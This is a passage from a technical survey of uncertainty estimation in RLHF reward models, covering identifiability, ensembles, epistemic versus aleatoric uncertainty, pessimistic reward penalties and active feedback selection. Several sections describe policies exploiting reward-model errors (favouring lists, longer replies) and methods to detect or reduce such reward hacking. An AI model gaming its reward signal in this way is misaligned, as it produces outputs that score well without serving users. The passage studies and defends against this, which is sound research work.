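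The constants don't affect a choice among replies to one prompt, because that choice depends only on differences between scores. They cause problems when a developer compares scores across prompts to find questions that a system handles badly, or combines several reward models. Suppose one model scores A and B at 1.85 and 1, and another scores them at 11.85 and 11. Both give a Δ of 0.85, yet the standard deviation of A's score across the two models is about 7. A cautious rule that takes the lower score for each reply would always use the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores towards zero. The penalty imposes a shared convention on the models, but it can't recover the true constants.

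In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study the general problem in tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. They ask which reward functions would still fit unlimited data from a given source. When more than one fits, the reward is only partially identifiable. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the functions that fit lead to the same result.

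Suppose a delivery robot starts and ends every run with empty hands. Adding 5 points to its reward whenever it picks up a parcel and subtracting 5 whenever it puts one down leaves the total for every run unchanged (ignoring any discount on later rewards), so comparisons of whole runs can't detect the change. This change is an example of potential shaping. Comparisons of short clips can detect it, because some clips end while the robot is still carrying a parcel. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. Comparisons of whole runs can't rule out potential shaping or determine the reward for anything that no run can reach.

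Noiseless choices reveal less because they don't show the size of reward differences. Choices between gambles can provide some of that information. Someone who prefers a guaranteed outcome to a coin toss between a better and a worse one reveals something about the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards. With unlimited choices between gambles, the only ambiguities left are the overall scale of the reward, potential shaping and events that no run reaches.

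Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so the developer can ignore it. Moving the robot to a new environment is riskier, because events that were impossible during training may become possible, and no earlier comparison constrained their reward. The risk is greater still when the reward is learned from demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself, demonstrations put no limit on the average reward of any action whose results have changed.

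They also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each can separate some reward functions that the other can't. But in a single environment, most sources leave similar ambiguities, so data from several environments look more promising. These theorems describe a best case because they assume unlimited data and a correct model of human choice.

### Estimating the spread in a large network

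A reward model built on a large language model has far too many weights to compute an exact posterior, so developers approximate it. The common methods vary different things, so they can detect different kinds of uncertainty. In the table, the embedding is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent a prompt and reply.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Small networks that turn the embedding into a score, each with its own random starting weights | The embedding |
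| Ensemble of adapters | Small sets of extra weights throughout the language model | The original weights and their pretraining |
| Dropout | Which randomly chosen parts of the embedding the program switches off | The trained weights |
| Bayesian last layer | The weights of one linear layer on top of the embedding | The embedding |

An ensemble's uncertainty estimate is the standard deviation of its members' scores. Suppose the members are linear heads trained on the 1,000 pairs that differ only in accuracy. These pairs provide no information about w₂, the weight on length, so each head keeps its random starting value for it. If those values have a variance of 1, the ensemble gives the right variance for length. But many training procedures pull all weights towards zero, which would make the heads agree on w₂ even though the data don't test it. *RewardUQ* instead pulls each head towards its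 own starting point.

For accuracy, the ensemble has the opposite problem and understates the uncertainty. Heads fully trained on identical data would agree almost exactly on w₁, although its true posterior standard deviation is 0.07. Some researchers therefore train each ensemble member on a different random resample of the comparisons.

An ensemble can also overstate the uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten linear heads on one frozen Gemma-2B model, using the same roughly 50,000 comparisons for each. They then scored replies from RewardBench, a benchmark of reply pairs with known preferred answers. The median variance across heads was above 3, or a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, which is enough to change a predicted choice from 50% to about 85%. The difference between the preferred and rejected replies' scores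 also varied widely across heads, so the heads didn't differ only by a constant for each prompt. Fully trained linear heads should agree wherever the data cover the features well, but the researchers stopped after half a pass through the data, so much of the disagreement may be left over from the random starting weights.

Dropout needs only one trained model. *RewardUQ* applies it to a model trained with DPO, whose score for a reply depends on how much more probable training has made that reply. It switches off a random 1% to 10% of the embedding, recalculates the score, and repeats this 20 times. The spread of these scores doesn't necessarily shrink as feedback accumulates. With a 10% dropout rate applied to the two features, a learned accuracy weight of 0.85 would give a standard deviation of about 0.28 after 1,000 comparisons and the same after a million. If the length weight were zero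 because no comparison had tested length, it would give no spread. Dropout therefore isn't automatically a measure of missing data, although large networks behave less extremely because they distribute information over many features.

The Bayesian last layer uses the formula for H directly. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors p(1 − p) because they change with the weights and recalculating them takes a lot of computation. In the example, omitting them gives a variance of 0.001 instead of 0.005. A constant multiplier could correct that, but clear preferences need a larger correction than close calls.

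### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* tests all four methods under the same conditions. The researchers trained models on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). They started from either Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. They tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, to limit the computation required. They tuned the settings on UltraFeedback and evaluated every model on RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

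Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. The main measure combines the two:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right and is confident on 40 of those 80 and on 2 of its 20 errors. Its ranking score is 40/84 − 2/36 = 0.42. If it were confident on 60 correct predictions and 8 errors, the score would rise to 0.49, although the share of confident predictions that are wrong would rise from 5% to 12%. The score is therefore better suited to a developer who wants many usable predictions than to one who mainly worries about a policy exploiting confident errors.

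Two further measures concern calibration. One compares predicted probabilities with how often people preferred the reply. The other checks whether the upper and lower bounds on those probabilities hold, which is easy to achieve with very wide bounds.

No method was consistently best. The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. Neither method can change the embedding, and both did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from a general model. When they started from general models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, whose training adjusts the network itself.

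Initialising from a Skywork model largely means using more feedback, because these models had already learned from roughly 100 to 400 times as many comparisons as the new training sets contain. The Bayesian layer's H includes only the new comparisons, so the earlier ones improve the features but are not treated as evidence when the variance is calculated.

The gains from increasing model size shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Confident errors fell more slowly with size than confident correct predictions rose, which fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Small models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5, but they too were slightly overconfident when they predicted a clear preference. Calibration errors typically stayed below 0.10 for the probabilities and 0.04 for the bounds, but the bound error rose sharply for heads on the general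 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers deliberately left out policy training, so their results don't show which method best protects against exploitation.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles in best-of-N selection and in reinforcement learning. With best-of-N, the Reddit summaries chosen by an ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

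But the ensemble's members made some of the same mistakes. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's scores, about half of the helpful assistant's replies were lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Lists were no more common among the replies people preferred than among those they rejected. Reddit summaries doubled in length, while news summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

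The two-feature example shows how such agreement can arise. If the more accurate reply is always longer, every linear model that starts with both weights at zero will learn equal positive weights for accuracy and length. The models all give length the same weight, so the ensemble's spread is zero, even though the posterior variance for length alone is 0.5.

Annotators had shown no preference for lists, so the lists did not come from a consistent annotator error. Having people compare lists with ordinary prose would probably have corrected the reward models. The uncertainty was epistemic and reducible, but the ensemble did not reveal it.

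Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nothing calculated from the members' scores alone can identify a shared error without further assumptions. If every member scores a reply 2 points too high, the scores are the same as if the reply were really 2 points better and nobody had made a mistake. Detecting the difference takes outside evidence, such as an answer key. For J members whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, they derive

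error variance of the average score = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

average disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1) / J

As ρ rises, the error of the average grows while the disagreement shrinks. In one of their tests, a panel of four automatic judges was worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, an error variance of 0.67σ² and a disagreement of 0.33σ². At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The correlation may be an overestimate because the researchers measured errors against another model's scores, and they prove that random error in those scores is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the judges.

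A second test avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. Choosing among 32 candidate answers by the average of five judges' scores gave a correct answer on 10% of the questions, although about 37% had a correct candidate. Averaging did 2.8 percentage points better than using single judges, and more elaborate ways of combining the scores were not significantly better than averaging. A very small model wrote the candidates, and only 3% were correct, so results may differ on other tasks.

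### When annotators differ in reliability

The formula for H treats all annotators as equally reliable. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a reliability s to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sΔ))

An answer then contributes s²p(1 − p) to H for each unit of feature difference. With Δ at 0.85, this is 0.52 when s is 2, 0.21 when s is 1 and 0.06 when s is 0.5. One answer from the most reliable of these people therefore adds as much to H as nearly nine from the least reliable. Someone with an s of zero answers at random and adds nothing to H, while someone with a negative s tends to pick the worse reply.

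The developer has to estimate s along with the reward. Choices depend only on the product sΔ, so the confidence intervals are wider than if the developer knew s. To account for this, the method subtracts the overlap between the two estimates:

information about the reward = H_rr − H_rs H_ss⁻¹ H_sr

H_rr is the information the developer would have if they knew everyone's reliability, H_ss is the information about reliability, and H_rs and H_sr are the overlap. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92% to 96% of the time.

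Liu and colleagues then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, predicting reliability from age, education, familiarity with language models and other characteristics. Their estimate for people aged 55 to 64 was 0.283 above the baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. The interval looks too narrow because the proof requires independent answers, and these came from about 1,500 people who gave about 28 comparisons each on average. As with Huang and colleagues' method, unusual but stable tastes can also be counted as unreliability.

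The intervals for Δ may be too wide, because the method adds the variances of the two replies' scores as if their errors were independent. Both scores come from the same estimated weights, so part of the error should cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

### Steering away from uncertain scores

A developer can use these estimates to make a policy avoid replies whose high scores rest on little evidence. Banerjee and colleagues did this with GPT-2 by penalising changes from the original policy more heavily where their ten heads disagreed. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with the ordinary penalty. A larger reward model scored 5% of the first group below the original policy, compared with 29% of the second, while average rewards did not differ significantly. The new method multiplies the penalty by the variance, which averaged more than 4 on the benchmark replies, so its policies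 may have been safer partly because they changed less overall.

Liu and colleagues tested selection by lower confidence bound, scoring the selected replies with a separate reward model. With 40 candidates per prompt, it raised the average score from 294.7 to 299.8. With 128 candidates, ordinary selection scored only 244.3, which suggests that the larger pool led it to pick more replies that the original reward model overrated. Selection by lower bound fell almost as far, to 249.7. The estimated variance therefore accounted for only a small part of this overrating. It covers uncertainty about the weights, but not errors from the frozen features or the assumed model of choice.

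## Telling the kinds of uncertainty apart

Developers use lower confidence bounds and similar penalties to keep a policy away from replies that the reward model has little evidence about. But scores can also vary because people disagree with each other or judge inconsistently, and penalizing that variation has quite different effects. A developer needs to know which kind of uncertainty a measure reflects before acting on it.

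### Two ways to predict 50%

The standard decomposition uses entropy, where 1 bit is the unpredictability of a fair coin toss. Take several reward models, each with its own probability p that a person picks reply A. Then

entropy of the average p = average entropy of the individual p's + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next answer. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, the unpredictability that would remain if we knew which model was right. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much we would learn from the next answer about which model is right, and it is zero when all the models agree.

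Suppose ten reward models all predict 50%. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. Now suppose five of them predict 2% and the other five 98%. The average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, so the remaining 0.86 bits are epistemic. The law of total variance gives the same kind of split, with p(1 − p) in place of entropy.

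This calculation uses only the models' predictions. Ten reward models might all predict 50% because the pair is a close call, or because they all lack the information to tell which reply is better. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, or it may be clear to a doctor but not to the model. Checking the model's calibration doesn't distinguish these cases, because half of the patients with this prediction could need a cast in either one.

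The same problem arises with preferences. Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance that people prefer reply A in each of 1,000 pairs. The pairs may all be toss-ups, where people pick A half the time, or they may be factual questions where people all recognise the one correct reply but the reward model can't. If the developer collects one judgment per pair, about 500 will favour A and 500 will favour B in either case. Collecting one judgment each on more such pairs would give the same even split, unless the reward model learned to tell correct replies from incorrect ones.

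Two independent answers per pair settle the matter. If the pairs are toss-ups, the two answers agree half the time. If every pair has a clear winner, they always agree. For anything in between,

average of p(1 − p) = share of pairs on which the two answers disagree / 2

If they disagree on 30% of the pairs, the aleatoric variance is half that, 0.15. The total variance at a predicted 50% is 0.25, so the epistemic variance is 0.10, and the true rates typically lie about 32 percentage points from that prediction. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the epistemic variance estimate is below 0.01.

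### Training a model on two answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this idea into a training method. Their model predicts two answers to the same question together, so for a comparison it outputs the probabilities of AA, AB, BA and BB. These also determine how its prediction of the second answer changes once it has seen the first, which they call cheating. A model that already has the right probability gains nothing by cheating, because the second answer is independent of the first. The size of the change therefore measures what the model is missing:

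epistemic variance = P(A) × [P(second answer is A, given that the first is A) − P(A)]

In the example with 30% disagreement, a calibrated model predicts A with 50% probability and raises this to 70% after seeing one A. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, as before.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true rates over all inputs the model treats alike. The proof assumes nothing about what the true rates look like. A variance of 0.001 guarantees that the true rate lies within 14 percentage points of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs, but at 0.10 the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

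They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that at least 50 people each sorted into ten categories. They also made a harder version by scrambling the middle of each image and adding categories. Because so many people labelled each image, the researchers could compare each method's estimated variance with its actual squared error:

| Method | Estimated, original | Actual, original | Estimated, harder | Actual, harder |
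|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network, all uncertainty counted as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network designed for uncertainty | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder images, but the disagreement among its members did not increase. The other methods were also trained on two labels per image, but with each label as a separate example, so the advantage of pair prediction came from keeping the two labels together rather than from having more labels.

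The method also works on free text, where a sentence may have a low probability because there are many ways to say the same thing. If a sentence's probability hardly rises after the model has seen it as someone else's answer, the low probability came from the variety of possible wordings. If it rises tenfold, the model didn't know whether the sentence was a possible answer. In another experiment, a small language model answered questions about the digits of π. Filtering on the ratio of the probability after to the probability before removed false statements at least as well as the usual methods, although a few malformed sentences produced absurd values.

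Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory from two answers per input to any number. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if the mixture of rates it predicts for a group of inputs matches the mixture of true rates in that group. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the group's true average aleatoric uncertainty. Two answers per input are enough to find the variance of the true rates, but not the shape of their distribution. In the example with 30% disagreement, half the pairs might have a rate of 18% and half a rate of 82%, or 60% of the pairs might be toss-ups and the rest unanimous. These two cases can't be told apart with two or three answers per pair. With four, all the answers agree on 44.5% of pairs in the first case and 47.5% in the second.

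A developer can use this method without retraining the reward model. Ahdritz and colleagues group inputs by an existing model's predictions, collect k answers for each input in a sample from each group, and use the observed mixture as the new prediction. With two answers per comparison, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that about 1,000 comparisons per group will give an error below 0.1 on their measure of distance between mixtures. On CIFAR-10H, the images with the highest epistemic share mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight close-ups, which people recognised easily, while those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous. More training images would probably help with the odd angles but not with the blur.

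### Who gives the second answer

Who the annotators are determines how much of the variance in preferences counts as aleatoric, though it may not matter much for a photograph. In the earlier example, two groups have opposite tastes for short and long replies. All of the variance of 0.244 counts as aleatoric if the two answers come from different people, but only 0.105 does if they come from the same person. The other 0.139 then counts as epistemic, because both answers depend on who that person is, and the reward model doesn't have that information.

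In general, anything the two answers share that the model lacks will look like missing knowledge, and any difference between them will look like noise. The answers also have to be independent. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it, or if two annotators have both seen the same AI verdict, the pair will look clearer than it is.

The test cannot detect consistent errors. If all annotators are biased toward longer responses, a model that correctly predicts their choices has zero epistemic variance.

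### Why a better loss is not enough

Collecting everything twice is expensive, so several methods try to train a model to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty from single answers. The model outputs a distribution over p instead of one value. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows why the obvious training loss doesn't work.

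That loss averages the ordinary loss over the distribution the model outputs. Suppose a person has picked A seven times and B three times. A model that outputs "p is exactly 0.7" has an average loss of 0.61. A model that outputs "p is either 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely" has an average loss of 0.73, even though ten answers only narrow p to between about 0.4 and 0.9. A single value always gives the lowest loss, so training pushes the model to put all its probability on one value of p, whether it has ten answers or ten thousand.

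A penalty for moving away from a prior distribution fixes this and can reproduce ordinary Bayesian inference, but the reported uncertainty then depends on the prior. Bengs and colleagues argue that this dependence is unavoidable. The true p for an input is a single number, so there is no true distribution over p for the model to match or for data to reveal.

This doesn't contradict the papers on repeated answers, because they measure something else. Bengs and colleagues study what a learner should believe about one p after seeing limited data. Johnson and colleagues, like Ahdritz and colleagues, measure how much the true p varies across inputs that the model can't distinguish, which is a fact about the world that repeated answers can reveal. The two quantities can differ widely. After a million answers, a reward model that is too simple may have a very narrow posterior and still fail to distinguish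 pairs whose true p is completely different.

### Objections to the division

The most common objection is that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which variables are recorded, as it did for the person who was sometimes in a hurry. It also depends on the choice of model. Bengs and colleagues point out that letting a learner choose from more flexible functions increases its epistemic uncertainty even when the data stay the same.

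The best reply is to accept this point and call uncertainty "irreducible" only relative to a specified kind of data, such as more clicks from the same people with the same inputs. That is enough for a developer deciding what data to buy.

A more technical objection is that the entropy terms can be misleading. Suppose a model has no information about a pair, so that every p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, which the formula splits into 0.72 bits aleatoric and 0.28 bits epistemic. Most of the uncertainty is then classed as irreducible before anyone has collected data, which seems odd. The aleatoric term is misleading when someone reads it as a measurement, because here it is a forecast of the entropy that will remain, on average, once p is known. That forecast will change as answers come in.

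A more serious problem for reward learning is that the formula measures uncertainty about answers rather than rewards. If Δ is equally likely to be −0.4 or 0.4, the mutual information is 0.028 bits. If Δ is equally likely to be 4 or 8, the mutual information is only 0.008 bits, because people would almost always pick A in both cases. Yet the reward difference is five times as uncertain in the second example, and a policy trained on average reward may depend on that difference. For training a policy, it is safer to measure the spread of Δ directly.

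The terms also vary in meaning between papers. "Epistemic" can refer to the width of a posterior, the disagreement in an ensemble, or the variation among inputs that a model treats alike. "Aleatoric" can refer to a person's inconsistency, differences between people, or whatever error remains after training. The distinction is still worth keeping, but readers have to check which data went into an estimate and what would reduce it, because the label alone doesn't show what a paper measured.

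These replies suggest a small change to the division by Metz and colleagues. Their three kinds are useful because they locate uncertainty in the person, the feedback process or the reward model, and each calls for a different remedy. Whether the uncertainty can be reduced is a separate question that depends on which data are available. Even the location can be hard to establish, because repeated answers from one person reflect both user uncertainty and noise in the process, and don't show whether the person's preference wavered or they pressed the wrong button.

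### What a mix-up costs

Suppose the reward model predicts 50% for the dose question, where one reply is right and the other is dangerous, so that Δ is either 4 or −4. If the developer takes this to mean that the replies are equally good, the policy may write either one. It will then be wrong half the time and lose 2 points on average compared with always being right. An expert could have quickly identified the right reply.

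The opposite mistake, treating real toss-ups as gaps in the reward model's knowledge, wastes money. If the developer buys ten more answers to each of 1,000 toss-ups, the 10,000 answers will mostly confirm that Δ is near zero. A developer can also make a mistake when cleaning data, by dropping comparisons as noise because an ensemble disagrees on them. Some of those comparisons would have reduced the reward model's uncertainty.

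### Pessimistic rewards

The distinction matters most when uncertainty changes the reward itself. In RLHF, the policy usually maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original policy

where β is the weight on staying near the original policy. A pessimistic method lowers the reward of uncertain replies before this step. With an ensemble, developers have used the average score minus some multiple of the variance, or simply the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both rules from one formula:

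1. Start with a distribution over the possible rewards r of a reply.
2. Imagine an adversary who replaces it with a worse distribution, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two.
3. The adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each r by e^(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight to low rewards.
4. The average reward under this new distribution, plus the adversary's payment, is the pessimistic reward:

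pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this simplifies to

pessimistic reward = μ − σ² / 2β

Suppose one reply has a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With β = 1, their pessimistic rewards are 2.9 and 1.5, so the first reply scores much higher. With β = 4, they are 2.97 and 3.00, so the second scores slightly higher. As β grows, the formula approaches the mean reward. As β approaches zero, the exact version of the formula approaches the lowest reward in the ensemble.

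The simplified formula can be very inaccurate when the rewards aren't normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a reply 4 points and two give it 0. With β = 2, the exact formula gives 2.35 and the simplified one 2.49. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives 0.40, but the simplified one gives −2.5, far below any of the ten scores. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members, the typical error is about 71% of the variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simplified formula for small ensembles because the exact one is very sensitive to a single low score.

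The formula is attractive because it replaces a setting that developers had to tune with one they already have. I wouldn't read too much into this, because Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy and the adversary for simplicity and acknowledge that the two need not be equal. They also derive μ + σ² / 2β, which rewards uncertainty, from a different, Bayesian argument. The case for pessimism therefore has to come from the worry that a policy will seek out overrated replies, not from the mathematics. The paper is theoretical and trains no policies, so it doesn't show how well the default works.

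### Disagreement and ignorance need different penalties

Hahami and colleagues say the penalty is useful only if σ² tracks epistemic uncertainty. To see why, suppose everyone values a plain reply at 0.5, while half of people value an unusual reply at 3 and the other half at −1. The unusual reply has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. With β = 2, the penalty is 1, which lowers the unusual reply's score to 0, below the plain reply's.

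Suppose instead that everyone agrees about the unusual reply, but the reward model was trained on few replies like it, so its estimate also has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. The score is again 0, and the policy again avoids the reply. If further feedback confirms the mean and reduces the variance to 0.04, the score rises to 0.99 and the policy chooses the unusual reply. The penalty for this lack of data is therefore temporary, provided somebody collects the feedback. When people disagree, no amount of feedback shrinks the variance, so the policy keeps avoiding the unusual reply even though its average value is higher.

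A permanent penalty on disagreement can be justified, since avoiding the reply may be right if the −1 stands for real harm to half the users. But this is a decision about how to weigh some people's interests against others', and the developer should make it openly, not as a side effect of handling missing data. There is also no reason for that decision to depend on β. If the variance comes from random error, the penalty is even harder to justify. A long technical answer may get scattered ratings because it is hard to judge, and the penalty would lower its score even if its average rating were exactly right.

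### How three methods use uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) try to measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their reward model, URM, outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. They treat the standard deviation as aleatoric uncertainty. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between the scores from an ensemble of three such models. They argue that high uncertainty of either kind makes a score unreliable, so they filter out or penalise both kinds.

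URM's standard deviation probably measures more than the aleatoric uncertainty it is meant to capture. URM learns it from how far the labels fall from the predicted mean, and that distance includes the reward model's own mistakes as well as variation in people's judgments. Consistent with this, both the standard deviation and the disagreement within the ensemble rose sharply on arithmetic problems, which were chosen as unfamiliar material.

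How well URM represents uncertainty also depends on how it is trained. One version draws a score at random from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from the label. On average this loss equals (mean − label)² + variance, so it is lowest when the variance is zero. Bengs and colleagues describe the same false certainty one level up, in distributions over predicted distributions. The sampling version was the most accurate on RewardBench, scoring 92.9% when built on one existing reward model and 89.9% on another, compared with 92.0% and 88.3% for the same model with a single score instead of a distribution. For their experiments on uncertainty, Lou and colleagues used a version trained by maximum likelihood, which represents the spread better but scored 91.7% and 87.6%.

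Using the uncertainty did improve policies. With reinforcement learning and no penalty, the trained model beat its starting point in 60.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Penalising replies above an uncertainty threshold raised this win rate at all three thresholds tested, and the loosest worked best. DPO training on all the pairs ranked by URM gave poor results, but training on only the less uncertain half gave better results than using the reward model recommended for that language model. These gains came from using URM's standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty. I suspect it helped because it partly detects unfamiliar replies, not because human disagreement is a sign of a bad reward.

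*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) makes that second assumption explicit. Its method, UARD, discounts an action when an ensemble disagrees about the action's long-term value or when annotators give it scattered rewards. It assumes that the expected error in the reward is bounded by a function that rises with both the ensemble's disagreement and the spread of the annotators' rewards. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, UARD cut cases of reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. Safety violations stayed near zero with 10% to 30% annotation noise.

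The annotators were simulated, though, so the programmer determined where they disagreed. The result shows that discounting works when annotators disagree where the reward is wrong. With real people, disagreement can be a poor guide to error. A shared preference for long responses produces a large error with little disagreement, and a divisive joke produces a lot of disagreement even if its average reward is correct.

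*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a weakness of GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of replies to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A good reply scores 8, and a long, repetitive one mistakenly scores 20. The four replies' mean score is 9, so the good reply gets −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, and training makes the good reply less likely.

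Their method, UARM, predicts a range of scores for each reply and adjusts its width on held-out data so that the range contains the labelled score at a chosen rate. Replies with wide ranges then count for less in training, whether their scores are high or low, whereas μ − σ² / 2β lowers an uncertain reply's score. Pan and colleagues report better calibration, less reward hacking and better final policies than standard GRPO on three preference data sets.

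The width of the range combines disagreement between people with uncertainty that more data could reduce. Even with unlimited data, the range would be as wide as the real spread of people's scores, so a divisive reply would always count for less. The coverage guarantee also assumes that new replies resemble the held-out ones, and a policy in training soon writes replies that don't. Collecting two independent scores for some of the policy's own replies would help with both problems. The developer could check whether the ranges still contain people's scores as often as guaranteed, estimate how much of the width comes from disagreement, and reduce a reply's influence based only on the remaining width.

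## Choosing which feedback to collect, and how much it helps

One way to target the gaps in a reward model is to collect scores on the policy's own replies. In active learning, a program picks each question using what it has learnt so far. Picking questions at random instead has been surprisingly hard to outperform with real human answers.

### Questions that are hard to predict but easy to answer

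Asking the question whose answer the reward model is least able to predict can fail, because the person may not be able to answer it reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast someone wants it to reach for a plate, where the speed could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, so the answer is unpredictable. But the two movements look the same, so the person can only guess.

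Volume removal, a popular rule at the time, has this fault. It picks the question whose answer should rule out the most reward functions. With two options, the quantity it maximises is 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the person picks the first option, averaged over the plausible reward functions. This is twice the total variance of the answer, so the person's randomness counts as much as the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question showing the same movement twice achieves the maximum. The rule works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on a different question before it finds this one.

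They instead pick the question with the highest information gain, which is the mutual information (the epistemic part) in the entropy decomposition. A question comparing two identical movements scores 0 bits. If Δ is equally likely to be 4 or −4, the question scores 0.87 bits, because the robot can't predict the answer but the person will find it easy to give. Volume removal rates the two questions equally.

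In the user study, 15 people taught simulated robots to drive and to toss objects, and 12 taught a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

However, the rule depends on its model of the person. In the medicine example, where Δ is also either 4 or −4, the rule gives an expected gain of 0.87 bits of information. Someone who half remembers the dose and is right 70% of the time provides only 0.12 bits, so the rule would favour a question this person can't answer well.

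Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule. They subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and prove that the robot should stop asking when every question's penalty exceeds its gain. The developer still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits of information justify a minute of someone's time.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

The calculation is harder for large language models because their uncertainty estimates are poor. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active learning on 92,858 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human answer to one, until it had 4,096 answers. They tried three selection rules, which picked the comparison with the least confident prediction, the one on which an ensemble disagreed most, or the one that a randomly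 chosen ensemble member scored highest. None of these rules significantly beat random selection.

Gleave and Irving suggest that the first rule failed because it mostly selected comparisons between similarly good options, where the answers are noisy. To examine the ensemble, they trained a model on all the human data and used it as an artificial annotator whose choice probabilities they knew exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. They suspected the members were too similar because all started from the same pretrained language model.

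*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) points to another cause. Developers collect answers in batches, and the questions with the highest uncertainty at any moment tend to be similar. In the paper's experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen by information gain were distinct. With a bonus added for prompts unlike those already chosen, the method needed 33% fewer answers than random selection on the Reddit data, and 68% fewer when the reward model was tested on summaries of news articles. Without the bonus, information gain again did no better than random selection on Reddit.

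The members of their ensemble also shared a single pretrained model, so similarity between members doesn't rule out useful selection. But the Reddit data had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, and some of the saving may come from spreading answers across them, which a developer could do without estimating uncertainty. The experiments measured how well the reward model predicted people's choices, not whether a policy improved.

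Better uncertainty estimates might help too. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the posterior over only a few directions in the network's weights, so updating it after each new answer takes little computation.

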